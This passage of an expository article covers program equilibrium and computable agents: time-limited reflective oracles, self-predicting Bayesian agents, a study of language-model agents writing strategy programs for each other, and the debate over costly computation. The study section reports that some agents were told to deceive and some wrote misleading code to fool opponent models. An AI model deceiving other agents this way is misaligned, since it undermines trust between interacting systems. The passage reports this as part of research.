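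None of this directly determines how long a real program takes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Practical 3-SAT solvers use other methods, and Computational Complexity predicts that the new algorithm will never beat them. Similarly, a problem about games can be PPAD-complete even if most of the games people want to solve are easy.

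### Oracles with a time limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle, partly because the oracle has to answer questions about programs that have no time limit. A time limit makes the oracle computable, but only if the limit applies to every program in a chain of questions.

Suppose the oracle only had to be right about programs that run in polynomial time. Let E be a program that, on input n, simulates another program A for n steps. If A has stopped by then, E returns A's output. Otherwise, E queries the oracle for E's output on input 2^n and returns the answer. E is fast, because writing down 2^n in binary takes only about n steps. But if E starts with n = 10, the chain of queries runs A for 10 steps, then 1,024, then about 10^308. The oracle would therefore have to give the correct output for every program that stops, so it would have PA degree, as unlimited reflective oracles do.

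Instead, we can fix a time limit T for all programs and allow questions only about programs with the same limit. There are then only finitely many questions, since a program can only write questions short enough to finish within the limit. The finite argument from Brouwer's theorem shows that consistent answers exist. If coin tosses have rational probabilities, the answers only have to satisfy finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. A program can solve such a system exactly using algebraic numbers.

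The method takes an enormous amount of computation, because even questions of up to 100 bits give about 10^30 unknown probabilities. A faster method would still have to solve very hard problems, because the oracle can solve them. For example, a program can toss 50 coins to choose values for the variables of a 3-SAT problem, and output 1 if they meet all the conditions. If there is a solution, the program outputs 1 with probability at least 2^−50, and otherwise with probability 0. Asking the oracle whether the probability is greater than 2^−51 therefore solves the problem with a single question.

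The oracle can also carry out long calculations that need little memory. One program performs a few steps, then queries the oracle for the output of a program that starts from the resulting state. That program does the same, and so on. Each program stops within the limit T, but the whole calculation can take exponentially many steps. Agents with limit T therefore probably can't compute the oracle's answers themselves, even though a program with far more time can.

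### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses unlimited reflective oracles for a new kind of learning agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, and the new agents also predict their own actions. Their hypotheses describe whole *universes* that include the agent itself, and the hypothesis class contains every computable universe. The oracle ensures that the class also contains universes with other agents of this kind, which gives the agents the grain of truth they need to learn to predict one another.

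Under such a prior, an agent's own action can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for FairBot and expects the other player to match its choice with probability q, whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q, so the agent cooperates if q is greater than 3/4. An agent that treats the other player's action as fixed always defects.

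The agents' prior favors such similarities because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take only slightly more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000.

Kalai and Lehrer's players approach a Nash equilibrium, but these agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. Whether this is rational is disputed. *Causal decision theory* recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything. Meulemans and colleagues side with *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news.

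The theory might be relevant to AI agents built on large pretrained models, because they also predict actions and observations together. But the convergence theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. It requires exact Bayesian updating with a grain of truth, and agents with the universal prior also need a reflective oracle.

### Language models that read each other's code

Other researchers have instead tested existing language models in games between programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first measured how well models understand strategies written as code. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and renamed classes, and 84%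 of the time when they replaced all names with meaningless strings. The models did worse on programs that make random choices. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, each agent submitted a Python program, each program received the other's code, and the programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could read the opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

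In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat. They became more complex in a second game, in which players moved around a grid collecting colored coins and could hurt the opponent by taking coins of the opponent's color. In both games, the programs analyzed the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. From the second stage on, a language model classified only 9.9% of the programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The agents mostly adapted between stages, so their cooperation resembles cooperation in ordinary repeated games more than cooperation between programs like FairBot.

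The setup meets the assumption that players exchange their source code reliably. But the programs didn't use formal proofs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't verify that any pair of programs was an equilibrium. They used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types of agent become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of only deceptive agents. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over. These results compare three sets of instructions, whereas a program equilibrium requires that no player can gain by switching to any other possible program.

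Cooperation may not need perfect predictions. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a program plays one round and copies its prediction of the opponent's move, and the prediction is wrong with probability e. The opponent gets 3(1 − e) on average by cooperating and 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e by defecting, so cooperating is better if e is below 2/7, or about 29%. The best model's error rates of 12% and 16% would be low enough. However, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured those rates on existing programs that nobody had written to fool a language model, and some of the deceptive agents did write misleading code.

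### The dispute over unlimited computing

Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to study agents with unlimited computing power. Defenders argue that if we can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are missing an idea and not just a faster computer. They often cite chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon pointed out that a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, but estimated that there are about 10^120 such lines. Practical chess programs kept the search but stopped it early and estimated the value of the positions they had reached.

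Mutual prediction is a good example for the defenders. Reflective oracles use random answers to solve the problem of two programs that simulate each other forever, even though the programs seem to need more time. Starting with a time limit would have made this solution harder to see. Similarly, the proof that two FairBots cooperate came before the version with limited proof lengths, which follows the same steps.

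Critics reply that limits can change the answer as well as the time needed to reach it. Binmore's 1987 argument about perfect prediction was part of this criticism. He wanted a theory of rational play to describe how players think, including when they stop calculating. Kamal Jain similarly argued that a market can't find an equilibrium if a laptop can't.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) includes the cost of computing in the players' payoffs. In an example from an earlier version, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), a player is asked whether a large number is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. In ordinary game theory, the only equilibrium is to work out the correct answer, however long the number. But if the calculation costs more than $1, giving up is better.

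With such costs, a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that 0.01 is subtracted from a program's payoff if it makes random choices. A random strategy earns the average of what its moves would earn, minus 0.01, so always playing the best of those moves is better. So no player randomizes in equilibrium. But if each player sticks to a single move, at least one of them doesn't win and would do better by switching. Nash's proof fails here because payoffs are no longer continuous, since the full 0.01 is subtracted as soon as a second move has any positive probability.

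Cooperation can also become possible when computation reduces a player's payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated 50 times, the best response to tit-for-tat may be to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This earns 3 instead of 2 in that round, but the player has to keep count of the rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra payoff is worth 0.9^49 at the start, or about 0.006. If keeping count reduces the player's payoff by more than this, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself.

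Defenders can answer that small costs have only small effects in some of these games. If both players choose randomly in the rock-paper-scissors example, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching, so an approximate equilibrium survives. Halpern and Pass themselves give conditions under which exact equilibria exist. But approximation also helps the critics, because continuous games require weak König's lemma for exact optimization, which real agents can usually do without. Unlimited agents can therefore face difficulties that limited ones avoid, while ignoring which calculations are worth doing.

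Agents remain partly idealized even when computation lowers their utility. In Halpern and Pass's equilibria, running a program lowers a player's utility, but finding the best program does not. If the search did too, players would have to decide how long to search, and that decision would also take computation.
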